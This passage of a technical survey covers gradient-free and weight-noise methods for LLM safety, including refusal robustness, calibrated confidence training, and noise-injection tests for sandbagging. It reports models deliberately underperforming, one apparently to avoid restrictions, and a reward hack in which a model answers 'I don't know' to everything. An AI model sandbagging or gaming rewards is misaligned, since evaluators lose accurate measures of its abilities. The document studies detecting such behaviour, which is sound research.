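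Others have applied flatness directly to safety training. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) restrict a SAM-like method to the 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety, much as the zeroth-order refinement focuses on sensitive layers. On Llama-3-8B, their method had a greatest curvature of 6.2, compared with 9.5 for the strongest baseline, and an average unsafe rate of 1.4% on four unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 2.1%. Their main experiments varied the requests and the training labels, not the weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) perturbed the weights in random directions, and its method kept a wider safety margin than all the baselines.

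The best evidence for zeroth-order steps comes from unlearning, which removes specified knowledge from a model. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) found that SAM made removed knowledge harder to restore. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then compared several optimisers, including SAM, gradient-based smoothing and a zeroth-order method, by testing whether knowledge returned after 4-bit quantisation or after 100 steps of retraining on the removed text. On a test using the Harry Potter books, the zeroth-order method let the least knowledge return. But it also removed less knowledge initially and did the most damage to what the model should have kept, so some of its apparent robustness may come from general damage.

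A hybrid that alternated blocks of gradient and zeroth-order steps avoided most of these drawbacks and beat SAM in both tests. Lang and colleagues suggest that zeroth-order steps lead to a different region of weights, since performance dropped when they blended the zeroth-order model with a gradient-trained one. If they are right, zeroth-order noise has an effect beyond the neighbourhood average. Ten steps that barely change a model are unlikely to move it to a different region, so the result supports longer alternation more than a brief refinement at the end.

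### Random and deliberate changes

A neighbourhood average measures the effect of random changes to the weights, but someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can choose the direction of the change. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in several models and found that even a very small change in that direction destroyed all the abilities they tested, including safety.

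They also prove a limit on how fast safety can fall in any direction, provided the user adds fresh noise to the weights before running the model. If the noisy model is safe with probability p, then after its weights move by a total distance D it is still safe with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established p = 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guarantee then drops to 50% once D reaches 0.0038. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues described earlier, training on Countdown moved a model's weights by a total of 1.0 with GRPO and 87 with ES.

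## Safety objectives without a usable gradient: reported confidence and human judgments

The training that made refusals withstand small changes used a loss on safety examples, and that loss has an ordinary gradient. Other safety objectives seem to lack one, such as getting a model to admit when it does not know an answer, or keeping harm below a limit that only people can judge. Researchers applied gradient-free search to both in 2026, and it worked on small models. But reinforcement learning also worked for the first objective, and it could probably use the same human judgments for the second.

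### Training a model to report what it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) presents ESMA (evolution strategy for metacognitive alignment), where metacognition means a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it does not. The method puts each question from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, to the model in two separate conversations. In one, the model answers the question. In the other, it is asked whether it knows the answer and may reply only "Yes" or "No". It cannot see the answer it gave in the first conversation, so it cannot check that answer before replying.

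Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the reply fits the result, meaning "Yes" with a correct answer or "No" with a wrong one. The reward is R = C + A:

| | Replies "Yes" | Replies "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

In each round, ESMA makes 32 copies of the model with added noise (σ = 0.001), asks each copy 256 questions in both forms, averages each copy's rewards and applies the usual ES update with α = 0.0005. The full 750 rounds require about 12 million responses.

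To see what this reward encourages, let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly and y the probability that it replies "Yes". The average reward is then

E[R] = 1 + y·(2p − 1)

Replying "Yes" raises the expected score whenever p is above one half. Improving the answer raises it in proportion to y, so getting a question right adds nothing if the model always replies "No" to it.

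If the reward is A alone, it becomes p·y + (1 − p)(1 − y), which falls as p rises whenever y is below one half. A model that mostly replies "No" then gains by answering wrongly. Park and colleagues saw this when they used A as the only reward with the usual learning rate. The model answered "I don't know" to every question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. ES therefore does hack a reward when the hack is easy to find, which limits the claim by Qiu and colleagues that it is less prone to reward hacking.

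### What ESMA changed

Simple agreement between the reply and the result is a poor measure. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google, answered 93% of the questions correctly and replied "Yes" to 96%, so the two agreed 91% of the time almost automatically. Park and colleagues instead use a measure from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model replies "Yes", and the false alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the replies carry no information, the two rates are equal and d′ is zero. Gemini 3 Flash had a d′ of only 0.68.

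The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 models before and after training. The hit and false alarm rates are calculated from other percentages in the study.

| Model | d′ | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% | 42.9% → 41.9% |
| 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

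All three Qwen models, a Gemma model and a Llama model became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only the smallest Qwen model became more cautious. After training, the 7B model claimed to know the answer to nearly half of the questions it got wrong, twice the share beforehand. The share of its claims that were wrong still fell from 33% to 27%, because it also claimed to know the answer to far more of the questions it got right.

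This follows from the reward, which favours "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If a confident wrong answer is dangerous, as in medicine, the threshold should be higher. Scoring a wrong answer with a "Yes" at −2 instead of 0 would raise the threshold to 75%.

Much of the 1.5B model's gain might have been possible without training. The original model gave "Yes" a higher probability for a correct answer than for a wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 75% after ESMA. If these probabilities follow bell curves, 67% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63, so moving the cut-off between "Yes" and "No" could have closed a good part of the gap. The same calculation gives only 0.36 for the original 3B model, where a new cut-off would have helped little.

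The skill carried over to other settings. When Park and colleagues told the models in a single prompt to say "I don't know" if necessary, the 3B model's choice to answer or abstain matched its actual knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. They also taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events and then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia, which raised its d′ on the invented facts from 0.20 to 0.65. Those events were not in the pretraining data, so familiarity with the topic cannot explain the result. The gains were smaller in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, between 0.14 and 0.21.

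They also suggest that a specialised part of the network may be responsible, because the largest 10% of the weight changes gave about three-quarters of the gain in d′ on the 1.5B model, while the smallest 60% alone gave almost none. As with the similar test by Ba and colleagues, a random walk could explain this. In a random walk, the largest 10% of changes would carry about 44% of any weak signal spread evenly over the weights, and the smallest 60% would carry about 13%. The influential weights were spread fairly evenly over the whole model.

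### Whether reinforcement learning can use the same reward

Park and colleagues chose ES because, as they put it, backpropagation cannot compute gradients across independent runs of the model. This is true but does not rule out reinforcement learning. If a is the answer and m the reply in the other conversation, the policy gradient is

∇E[R] = E[R(a, m)·(∇log π(a; θ) + ∇log π(m; θ))]

Each log-probability has a gradient within its own conversation, so no gradient has to pass from one conversation to the other.

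Sharing the reward adds noise, since a wrong answer gets some credit when the reply fits. Because only two replies are possible, an engineer can remove most of this noise by having the program compare them directly instead of sampling them. If the model answers a question correctly in eight of ten samples, "Yes" earns an average reward of 1.6 and "No" earns 1.

The experiments confirm that reinforcement learning can use the reward. The supervised baseline trained the model to reply "Yes" or "No" according to whether it had just answered correctly.

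| Method | d′, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | d′, 3B | Accuracy, 3B | Training time, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% | – |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 38.8% | – | – | – |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% | 6.2 hours |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% | 16.3 hours |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% | 3.8 hours |

GRPO achieved about two-thirds of ESMA's gain in d′ on the smaller model and about four-fifths on the larger one. ESMA was also faster, and it outperformed GRPO on three other sets of questions. Park and colleagues still accept that reinforcement learning is "a viable direction".

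The size of that lead is uncertain. For PPO and GRPO, the researchers tuned only the penalty for drifting from the original model, trying three values. They used one learning rate and a group size of four. They do not explain how they divided the reward between the two conversations. The 99% confidence interval for ESMA's lead over GRPO, 0.17 to 0.29 on the smaller model, accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

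Two further results are hard to interpret. ESMA raised the 3B model's accuracy by 15 points and GRPO did not raise it, although both rewards included correctness. A model can hardly learn enough new facts from other trivia questions to explain this gain, which may come mostly from giving answers in the expected form. On the invented facts, PPO and GRPO erased what the model had just learned before its d′ could improve, while ESMA preserved that knowledge. Hoy and colleagues found the opposite, that GRPO caused less forgetting than ES, so the reinforcement learning settings in the ESMA comparison may have been unsuitable.

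Other researchers have trained reported confidence with reinforcement learning alone. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model writes an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

R = C − (q − C)²

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability of being correct. This training improved the accuracy of the stated confidence, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score for the same purpose. In both studies the model can see its answer when it states its confidence, so neither tests the case where the answer and the confidence come from separate conversations.

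A model can also be well calibrated and still have a low d′. If it gives every answer a confidence of 43% and is right 43% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Park and colleagues used a gradient method to reduce the 1.5B model's average calibration error from 80% to 8%, but its d′ rose only from 0.20 to 0.43.

### Keeping harm below a limit during training

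In ESMA, a program can check whether an answer is correct. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider objectives that only people can judge, and aim to keep the model within a limit on harm at every step of training. This matters when evaluators read responses from a partly trained model or users already depend on the model. Zeroth-order methods add another risk because people must also read responses from perturbed copies of the model.

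Their method, ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient), does not differentiate the policy, despite its name. Let H(θ) be the average helpfulness of the responses and m(θ) the margin, which is the average harmlessness minus the required minimum. The method maximises

H(θ) + η·log m(θ)

This is the same kind of log barrier that ISAR uses to protect working starting states. The objective's gradient is ∇H + (η/m)·∇m, so harmlessness gets more weight as the margin m shrinks. With η = 0.05, that weight is 0.06 at a margin of 0.89 and 1 at a margin of 0.05.

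Nobody can observe the margin directly. Evaluators only say whether a response is acceptable, and they disagree. Chen and colleagues assume that a response with margin x is acceptable to an evaluator with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If 60% of evaluators accept a response, the estimate of x is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Averaging these estimates over many responses gives an estimate of m.

Overestimating the margin would make the barrier too weak when the true margin is small. The method therefore subtracts a confidence width w from the estimate and uses the resulting lower bound. In the language-model test, w was 2.86 standard errors. If the estimate is 0.17 and w is 0.14, for example, the barrier is computed from a margin of 0.03, and the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.3 to 1.7.

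Each step then works as follows:

1. Generate 1,024 responses with the current model, ask 256 evaluators whether each one is acceptable, and compute the lower bound on the margin.
2. Make 512 perturbed copies, each in a different random direction. Have each copy answer a prompt from step 1 with the same random numbers for choosing tokens, so the two responses differ only where the perturbation changes a choice.
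3. Ask 256 evaluators which response in each pair is more helpful and which is less harmful. Estimate the two slopes from their votes.
4. Move the weights along the combined slope, with a step short enough to use up at most half of the margin.

The lower bound also limits the size of the perturbations, so that the copies stay within the limit too.

### The test on Qwen2.5-3B

The test used simulated votes instead of human ones. Two existing reward models scored every response for helpfulness and harm, and a program drew random votes from the scores. The comparison method, from *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026), is also zeroth-order and maximises H + λ·m. λ rises while the model violates the limit and falls while it stays within it. The method therefore reacts only after a violation, and the model swings back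 and forth across the limit.

Helpfulness started at 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 5. The final values are averages over the last 100 of 300 steps.

| Method | Steps beyond the limit | Clearly beyond it (two standard errors) | Lowest margin | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0% | 0.03 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | 31.3% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No limit on harm | 91.7% | 91.4% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

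Caution reduced helpfulness by 0.20 points, more than a third of the primal-dual method's gain. Some of that method's lead came from breaking the limit. At the steps where it stayed within the limit, its helpfulness averaged 2.86.

In a simulated problem with 18 parameters, the primal-dual method broke a limit at 66.6% of the steps, and at 64.1% when it also used the paired random numbers of step 2. The pairing improves the slope estimates but hardly reduced the violations, which suggests that the swings in λ caused the difference.

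The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a model can satisfy it and still give some very harmful responses. The formal guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − T·δ, where T is the number of steps and δ is the error rate allowed per step. The language-model test used T = 300 and δ = 0.1, which makes this bound negative, so the guarantee did not cover that test. The absence of violations is therefore an experimental result from three runs.

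Chen and colleagues also kept the search small by freezing the model and training only eight numbers, which set the strength of two directions at four places in the network. One direction ran from unsafe towards safe responses, and the other from less helpful towards more helpful responses. The researchers computed both directions from a public dataset before the search. Directions taken from the structure of the weights alone barely changed either score, even when they changed almost every response. The starting point already pushed the model towards safety, so the search only had to find how much of that push to give up for helpfulness.

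Even so, each step used 524,288 votes, for a total of about 157 million. The theoretical bound on the number of votes contains a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters could require up to 32 times as many votes. The bound may be far from what a real problem needs, but it gives no reason to expect the method to work on all 3 billion weights.

The search also probably didn't have to be gradient-free. Step 1 already gives every response its own harmlessness score, which a policy gradient could use directly. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work by Ni and Kamgarpour that combined a log barrier with policy gradients when explicit scores were available. Chen and colleagues avoid training a reward model on the votes because the policy could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. That is a good reason to use the votes directly, but it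 doesn't justify perturbing the weights.

### Which objectives require a search over weights

In its post *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (February 2026), Cognizant AI Lab presents ESMA as evidence that ES can optimise criteria that combine several signals "without requiring differentiable reward structures". GRPO's results with the same reward show that this is not unique to ES. Whether a gradient method can replace the search depends on what the score depends on:

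| The score depends on | Example | Gradient-based alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One response | A judge's grade for a refusal | Policy gradient |
| Several responses together | ESMA's reward, or a fairness gap between two groups | Policy gradient with a shared reward |
| The worst case that a simulator or verifier finds | A vehicle's closest approach to a pipe | Softened score |
| Weights that can take only a few values | Any objective for a 4-bit model | Straight-through estimate |

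A policy gradient is usually enough when each response has its own score. The judge's reward is an example in principle, since both ESPG and GRPO use it. As described earlier, policy gradients fail when good responses almost never appear or when all sampled responses score the same.

For human preferences, even sampling may be unnecessary. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on stored pairs of responses, with a differentiable loss that falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (Huang and Galatolo, 2026) applied the two-point estimate to this loss on a model with 1.5 billion weights. With plain random directions, the trained model won 25.8% of comparisons with the model it started from and lost 37.4%. When the noise was restricted to directions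 that distinguish preferred from rejected responses inside the network, it won 34.6% and lost 28.6%, and performed about as well as a model trained by gradient-based DPO. On long texts, training needed 11 gigabytes of memory instead of 27. The search therefore saved memory, but on an objective that gradients can also optimise.

Policy gradients are harder to use when several responses share one score. If the only feedback is the average quality of n responses, the program has to credit every response with the same number, although each contributed only a small part of it. It then needs about n times as many samples as it would with separate scores. This at most doubles the number of samples for ESMA's two outputs, but it is a serious problem for a hundred outputs.

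A score computed over many responses can often be divided among them. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages, so each response's contribution is known, and the chain rule extends this to smooth functions of averages such as d′. This doesn't work when a judge gives a single verdict on the whole set, for example by reading a hundred harmless-looking answers and deciding whether together they amount to instructions for a weapon. In theory, ES has an advantage here because it assigns the score to the weights of each perturbed copy of the model rather than to individual responses. Neither ESMA nor ZO-LBPG tests this kind of objective.

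Worst-case scores contain a minimum, which passes the slope of a single moment and ignores all others. The usual remedy is a softened minimum:

softmin(x₁, …, x_T) = −(1/k)·log Σ exp(−k·x_t)

A small k spreads the gradient across too many moments. In a run of 30 moments where the margin is −0.1 once and 0.1 otherwise, the one violation gets only 20% of the weight with k = 10. With k = 100, the violation gets practically all the weight, but the gradient can then jump whenever another moment becomes the worst. Gradient ascent on a softened score repaired nothing in the vehicle controllers, but reinforcement learning could use the worst-case score directly as its reward.

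A formal verifier examines the whole network instead of a sampled action, so there is no action whose probability a policy gradient could raise or lower based on the verdict. Some training methods calculate differentiable bounds on the network's possible outputs, but these can be much looser than the verifier's analysis.

A search over weights can use the verdict directly, though this is rarely practical. Verisig took roughly three hours for one pass over the underwater vehicle's starting regions, so a single ES round with 30 copies would take about four days on the same processors. The round is also wasted if no copy gains or loses a proof, because all the scores are then equal.

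### Models with low-precision weights

Quantised models pose a different problem because a 4-bit weight has only 16 levels, so a small update leaves it unchanged. Straight-through estimation works around this by running the model with rounded weights, computing the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1, and using it to update a high-precision copy of the weights.

This can go wrong even with one weight. Suppose the weight can be 0 or 1 and the loss is (weight − 0.3)², so 0 is the better choice. Gradient descent raises the hidden weight while it is below 0.5 and lowers it once it passes 0.5, so the rounded weight keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The hidden copy also takes up the memory that quantisation was meant to save.

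Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, search over the integer weights directly. Their method, QES, rounds the noise at random to whole steps, scores the copies as usual, and carries the part of each update that rounding removes over to the next round:

1. Compute the desired change u = α·ĝ + γ·e, where ĝ is the ES estimate of the slope and e is the remainder from earlier rounds.
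2. Change the weight by u rounded to the nearest whole number.
3. Store the difference between u and the rounded change as the new e.

With γ = 1 and a steady update of 0.2, the total reaches 0.6 in the third round and the weight moves by one level. With γ = 0.9, which Xu and colleagues call standard, old remainders shrink each round, so a steady update below 0.05 never moves the weight.

The remainders would take four times as much memory as the 4-bit weights, so QES does not store them. It keeps the random seeds and scores from about the last 50 rounds and recalculates the remainders from them each time.

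The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved after 300 rounds. QuZO is an earlier zeroth-order method for quantised models.

| Model and format | Untrained | QuZO | QES, remainders stored | QES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 4-bit | 3.5 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 8-bit | 4.2 | 4.5 | 22.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 4-bit | 2.8 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 8-bit | 4.5 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 37.4 |

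QES clearly learned where QuZO mostly did not, but the 4-bit models reached only about half the accuracy that Qiu and colleagues obtained with 500 rounds of ES on the unquantised versions. Xu and colleagues reject straight-through estimates as unstable and too demanding of memory, but they report no results for any gradient method.

Wu, Lin and Yao (2026) make that comparison in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*. They trained 4-bit models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on MASSIVE, where a model turns a request into a structured command. L4Q uses a straight-through estimate of the gradient. PV-Tuning alternates between the discrete weights and continuous auxiliary values.

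| Method | GSM8K, Qwen3 0.6B | GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B | MASSIVE, Qwen3 0.6B | MASSIVE, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 4-bit | 27.1 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| QES | 28.8 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 43.6 |
| L4Q | 29.9 | 31.1 | 48.3 | 53.4 |
| PV-Tuning | 38.7 | 36.9 | 58.7 | 64.5 |
| GradCodeS | 45.7 | 40.5 | 65.9 | 67.4 |

QES performed worse than every gradient-based method here, including the straight-through one. These tasks favour gradient-based methods because the training data contain correct answers and the loss is differentiable. QES might do better when the only feedback is a score for a finished response, as in Countdown. Neither study compares QES with a policy gradient method on the same low-precision weights.

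Engineers can also keep the low-precision weights fixed and train a small high-precision adapter by gradient descent. This works well as long as the adapter stays separate. On Llama 3.2 1B, Wu and colleagues measured 38.2% on GSM8K with the adapter separate. When they merged it into the model and rounded the result to 4 bits, the score fell to 24.8%, slightly lower than with no training. A safety correction trained this way could be lost the same way, so an engineer has to test the weights that users will run.

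Another workaround is to search only over continuous values. Groups of quantised weights share a scale factor, which is an ordinary decimal number. *Fine-Tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Shang et al., 2026) perturbs these factors and leaves the integer weights unchanged. For 4-bit models, this needs less than an eighteenth of the memory of full 16-bit training. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, it did about as poorly as QES on GSM8K.

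GradCodeS, the paper's own method and the best in the table, combines both approaches. It computes a gradient, converts it into a preferred direction on the grid of permitted values, and draws several random candidates near that direction. It then runs the actual 4-bit model with each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss, or the current weights if none is better. The search selected a new candidate 68% of the time when guided by the gradient, compared with 6% for plain Gaussian noise.

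## Random weight noise as a test for hidden abilities

In the cases so far, researchers searched for changed weights to keep, but random changes can also help them test a model, mainly for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous skill from regulators, or a model might underperform to avoid restrictions. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found that adding noise to the weights often raises the scores of sandbagging models. But noise can also raise the scores of honest models, and the signal was much weaker in a later test on better-disguised sandbagging.

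### The noise sweep

The test has two premises. Noise should not substantially improve a model that already shows its full ability, except in very rare cases. In a sandbagging model, noise should sometimes break the underperformance first and leave enough of the hidden ability intact for the score to rise. Tice and colleagues test a model as follows:

1. Measure its score b without noise.
2. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0001 to the weights and measure the score again. Repeat with fresh noise at each level up to σ = 0.01, in steps of 0.0001.
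3. Run this sweep with five random seeds, and let m be the highest score of any copy.
4. Compute the improvement ratio φ = m/b.

The five sweeps produced 500 noisy copies. The models became incoherent when σ exceeded 0.01. On AI2, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B had a ratio of 2.44 when sandbagging and 1.07 when answering normally.

The sweep has to cover a wide range of noise levels because the most useful level varies between models. It was 0.0004 for Mistral-7B and 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B on general knowledge, but 0.0052 for a version of DeepSeek Math 7B on school mathematics. When the researchers tried 100 seeds at these levels, the sandbagging models' best scores kept rising with the number of seeds.

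### Three kinds of sandbagging

Tice and colleagues tested eight models, from small Phi-3 models to Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights. They produced sandbagging in three ways:

- **By prompt:** an instruction tells the model to get many or most answers wrong.
- **By password:** fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password.
- **By incentive:** the instructions ask for the model's best performance, but a developer's note in a file says that the model will not be deployed if it scores above 5% in arithmetic.

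The table gives a selection of the average ratios. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

| Model and test | Kind of sandbagging | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AI2 | Prompt | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
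| Llama-3.1-70B, AI2 | Prompt | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The highest honest average in the study was 1.14 and the lowest sandbagging average was 1.18, so a single cut-off would narrowly separate the two groups of averages, but individual measurements overlap. A small decision-tree classifier using only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training, compared with 86.7% for a linear classifier. The 96.2% is an average over models, and it gives equal weight to Llama-3.1-70B, with six measurements, and Llama-3-8B, with 50. Weighted by number of measurements, the accuracy is about 95%.

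Half of these measurements came from sandbagging models, which is probably a far higher share than an evaluator would see in practice. If one model in a hundred sandbagged, and the classifier was right about 96% of sandbagging models and 96% of the others, about four in five of the models it flagged would not be sandbagging.

A high ratio also doesn't always mean that the noise revealed knowledge. No score can exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 implies that it got at most about 10% of the questions right without noise. Random guessing on questions with four options gives 25%, so noise that only made the model ignore its instruction and guess would produce a ratio of at least 2.5. Phi-3-medium's low score without noise was already suspicious, because a model has to know many of the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

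The result for Mistral Large is the most relevant to real sandbagging, because nobody told the model to underperform. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise, and two noisy copies solved all 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a copy with an independent two-thirds chance of getting each answer right would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries. The original model often wrote in its reasoning about staying below the threshold, while the two perfect copies did not comment on the note.

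The sandbagging was fragile even without noise. When Tice and colleagues removed a remark in the instructions that the answers were being monitored, the model returned to full performance. Noise may have worked similarly, by making the model less sensitive to part of the prompt. The researchers say they don't know whether the method would work on sandbagging that arises during a model's original training.

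### How luck and low scores raise the ratio

The ratio compares the best of many noisy scores with one ordinary score, so it would usually exceed 1 even if noise made no real difference. Suppose that a test has 100 questions and that 100 of the copies have noise mild enough to leave their true accuracy unchanged. The noise changes only which questions they get right. The best copy would then score as follows:

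| True accuracy | Expected best score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 1.07 |
| 60% | 72% | 1.20 |
| 25% | 36% | 1.45 |
| 10% | 18% | 1.82 |

Shared mistakes would reduce the effect, as in the earlier example of lucky copies. If half of the variance were shared, the ratio at 25% accuracy would fall from 1.45 to about 1.3. Shared mistakes may be why the honest models in the study had ratios closer to 1.

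The table also shows that luck inflates the ratio most when the original score is low. Sandbagging lowers the score by definition, so part of the gap between the two columns of the earlier table would appear even if noise revealed no hidden abilities. Tice and colleagues compared each sandbagging model with the same model at its normal, higher score. A stricter control would be a weaker model that gets the same low score without sandbagging.

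### Honest models that improve with noise

Evidence from 2026 also challenges the first premise, since random changes to large honest models often match or beat the original, as described earlier. The experiments by Cendra and colleagues provide the data to calculate comparable ratios for ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the average score of the best of 200 randomly changed copies divided by the original model's score, first on the questions used to choose the copy and then on new ones.

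| Task and model | Ratio on the selection questions | Ratio on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 2.06 | 15.9 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.11 | 1.15 |
| Countdown, 3B | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 1.07 | 1.02 |

On Countdown, the selection ratios of about 2 would make all three models look like sandbaggers. For the two larger models, most of the apparent improvement disappears on new questions. The smallest model's improvement is real but small, from 0.35% of new questions solved without noise to 5.58% with it. An evaluator can avoid both problems by retesting the best copy on new questions and reporting the gain in percentage points.

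These results weaken the premise but do not completely overturn it. Dufour and colleagues found that unselected random copies of OLMo 3 7B averaged 69.4% on new Countdown questions, compared with 67.7% for the original, so a typical random copy of this honest model was only slightly better. However, the test uses the best of 500 copies, so the premise has to hold for that copy.

The conflict could in theory be resolved the other way, if the models that improved with noise were themselves sandbagging. *Neural Thickets* considers this explanation and rejects it for three reasons:

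- Random search also improved the base version of OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and methods are public and contain no deliberate sandbagging. A vote among 50 selected copies raised its Countdown score from 9.8% to 30.2%.
- It improved a model with only 0.5 billion weights, which seems too small for strategic behaviour.
- It usually did better than a vote among the unchanged model's own answers, which should also recover knowledge that a model shows only occasionally.

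The first reason is the strongest. The third is weaker because Dufour and colleagues obtained much better results from plain voting. None of the three rules out ordinary under-elicitation, in which a model scores below its ability because of an unfamiliar format or a poor prompt. This is likely in a base model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Noise can correct this too, so the score can rise even if the model wasn't hiding anything on purpose.

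Noise in the weights can also weaken refusals, so a higher score on a test of dangerous knowledge may only mean that the model refuses less often.

### The auditing game

Researchers have also tried the test on models trained specifically to escape detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest between a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them. It classified only one model correctly when it could not train the models, and two when it could.

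Both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, came from Llama-3.3-70B and used a password. Cedar imitated the output probabilities of a weaker model across many tasks, while Oak underperformed mainly on Intercode CTF, a set of computer security challenges.

The blue team did not use noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried it only afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so even a clear success would not have shown that the blue team could have won with it. They call the method "fuzzing", a term from software testing, and add low-rank noise through adapters because it is faster. On models prompted to sandbag, this version gave ratios of about 2, in line with the original study.

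The average ratio for Cedar and Oak was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to classify individual cases. If the ratios are normally distributed, a random sandbagging case has a higher ratio than a random honest one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

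One reason for the low ratios is that these models hid less. The password shows how high the ratio could have gone if noise had recovered everything:

| Model and task | Score when sandbagging | Score with the password | Ratio after full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
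| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |

A model that sandbags by a few points can never reach a ratio of 2, yet those points may decide whether it stays below a safety threshold. But the average in the last column is 1.48, so a ratio of 1.094 means that noise typically recovered only a small part of the hidden ability.

More importantly, the ratio did not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. Fine-tuning had left Cedar and Oak somewhat worse than the original Llama model on several tasks, even with the password. The further a model had fallen below the original on a task, the more noise tended to help, with a correlation of 0.74. The trend was about the same with and without the password. For example, the red team had not trained Oak to sandbag on BIG-Bench Hard, but it scored 80% there, eight points below the original, and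 noise raised that score too. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fuzzing can show where a model underperforms, but not why.

Computing time is another obstacle. Tice and colleagues needed about 500 minutes on one graphics processor for each combination of model and multiple-choice test, and about five times as long for written mathematics. Running time rises quickly for tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. Testing 500 copies on 100 such tasks of ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Taylor and colleagues saw a signal on such tasks, but it was noisier than on simple questions.

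### Noise in the activations

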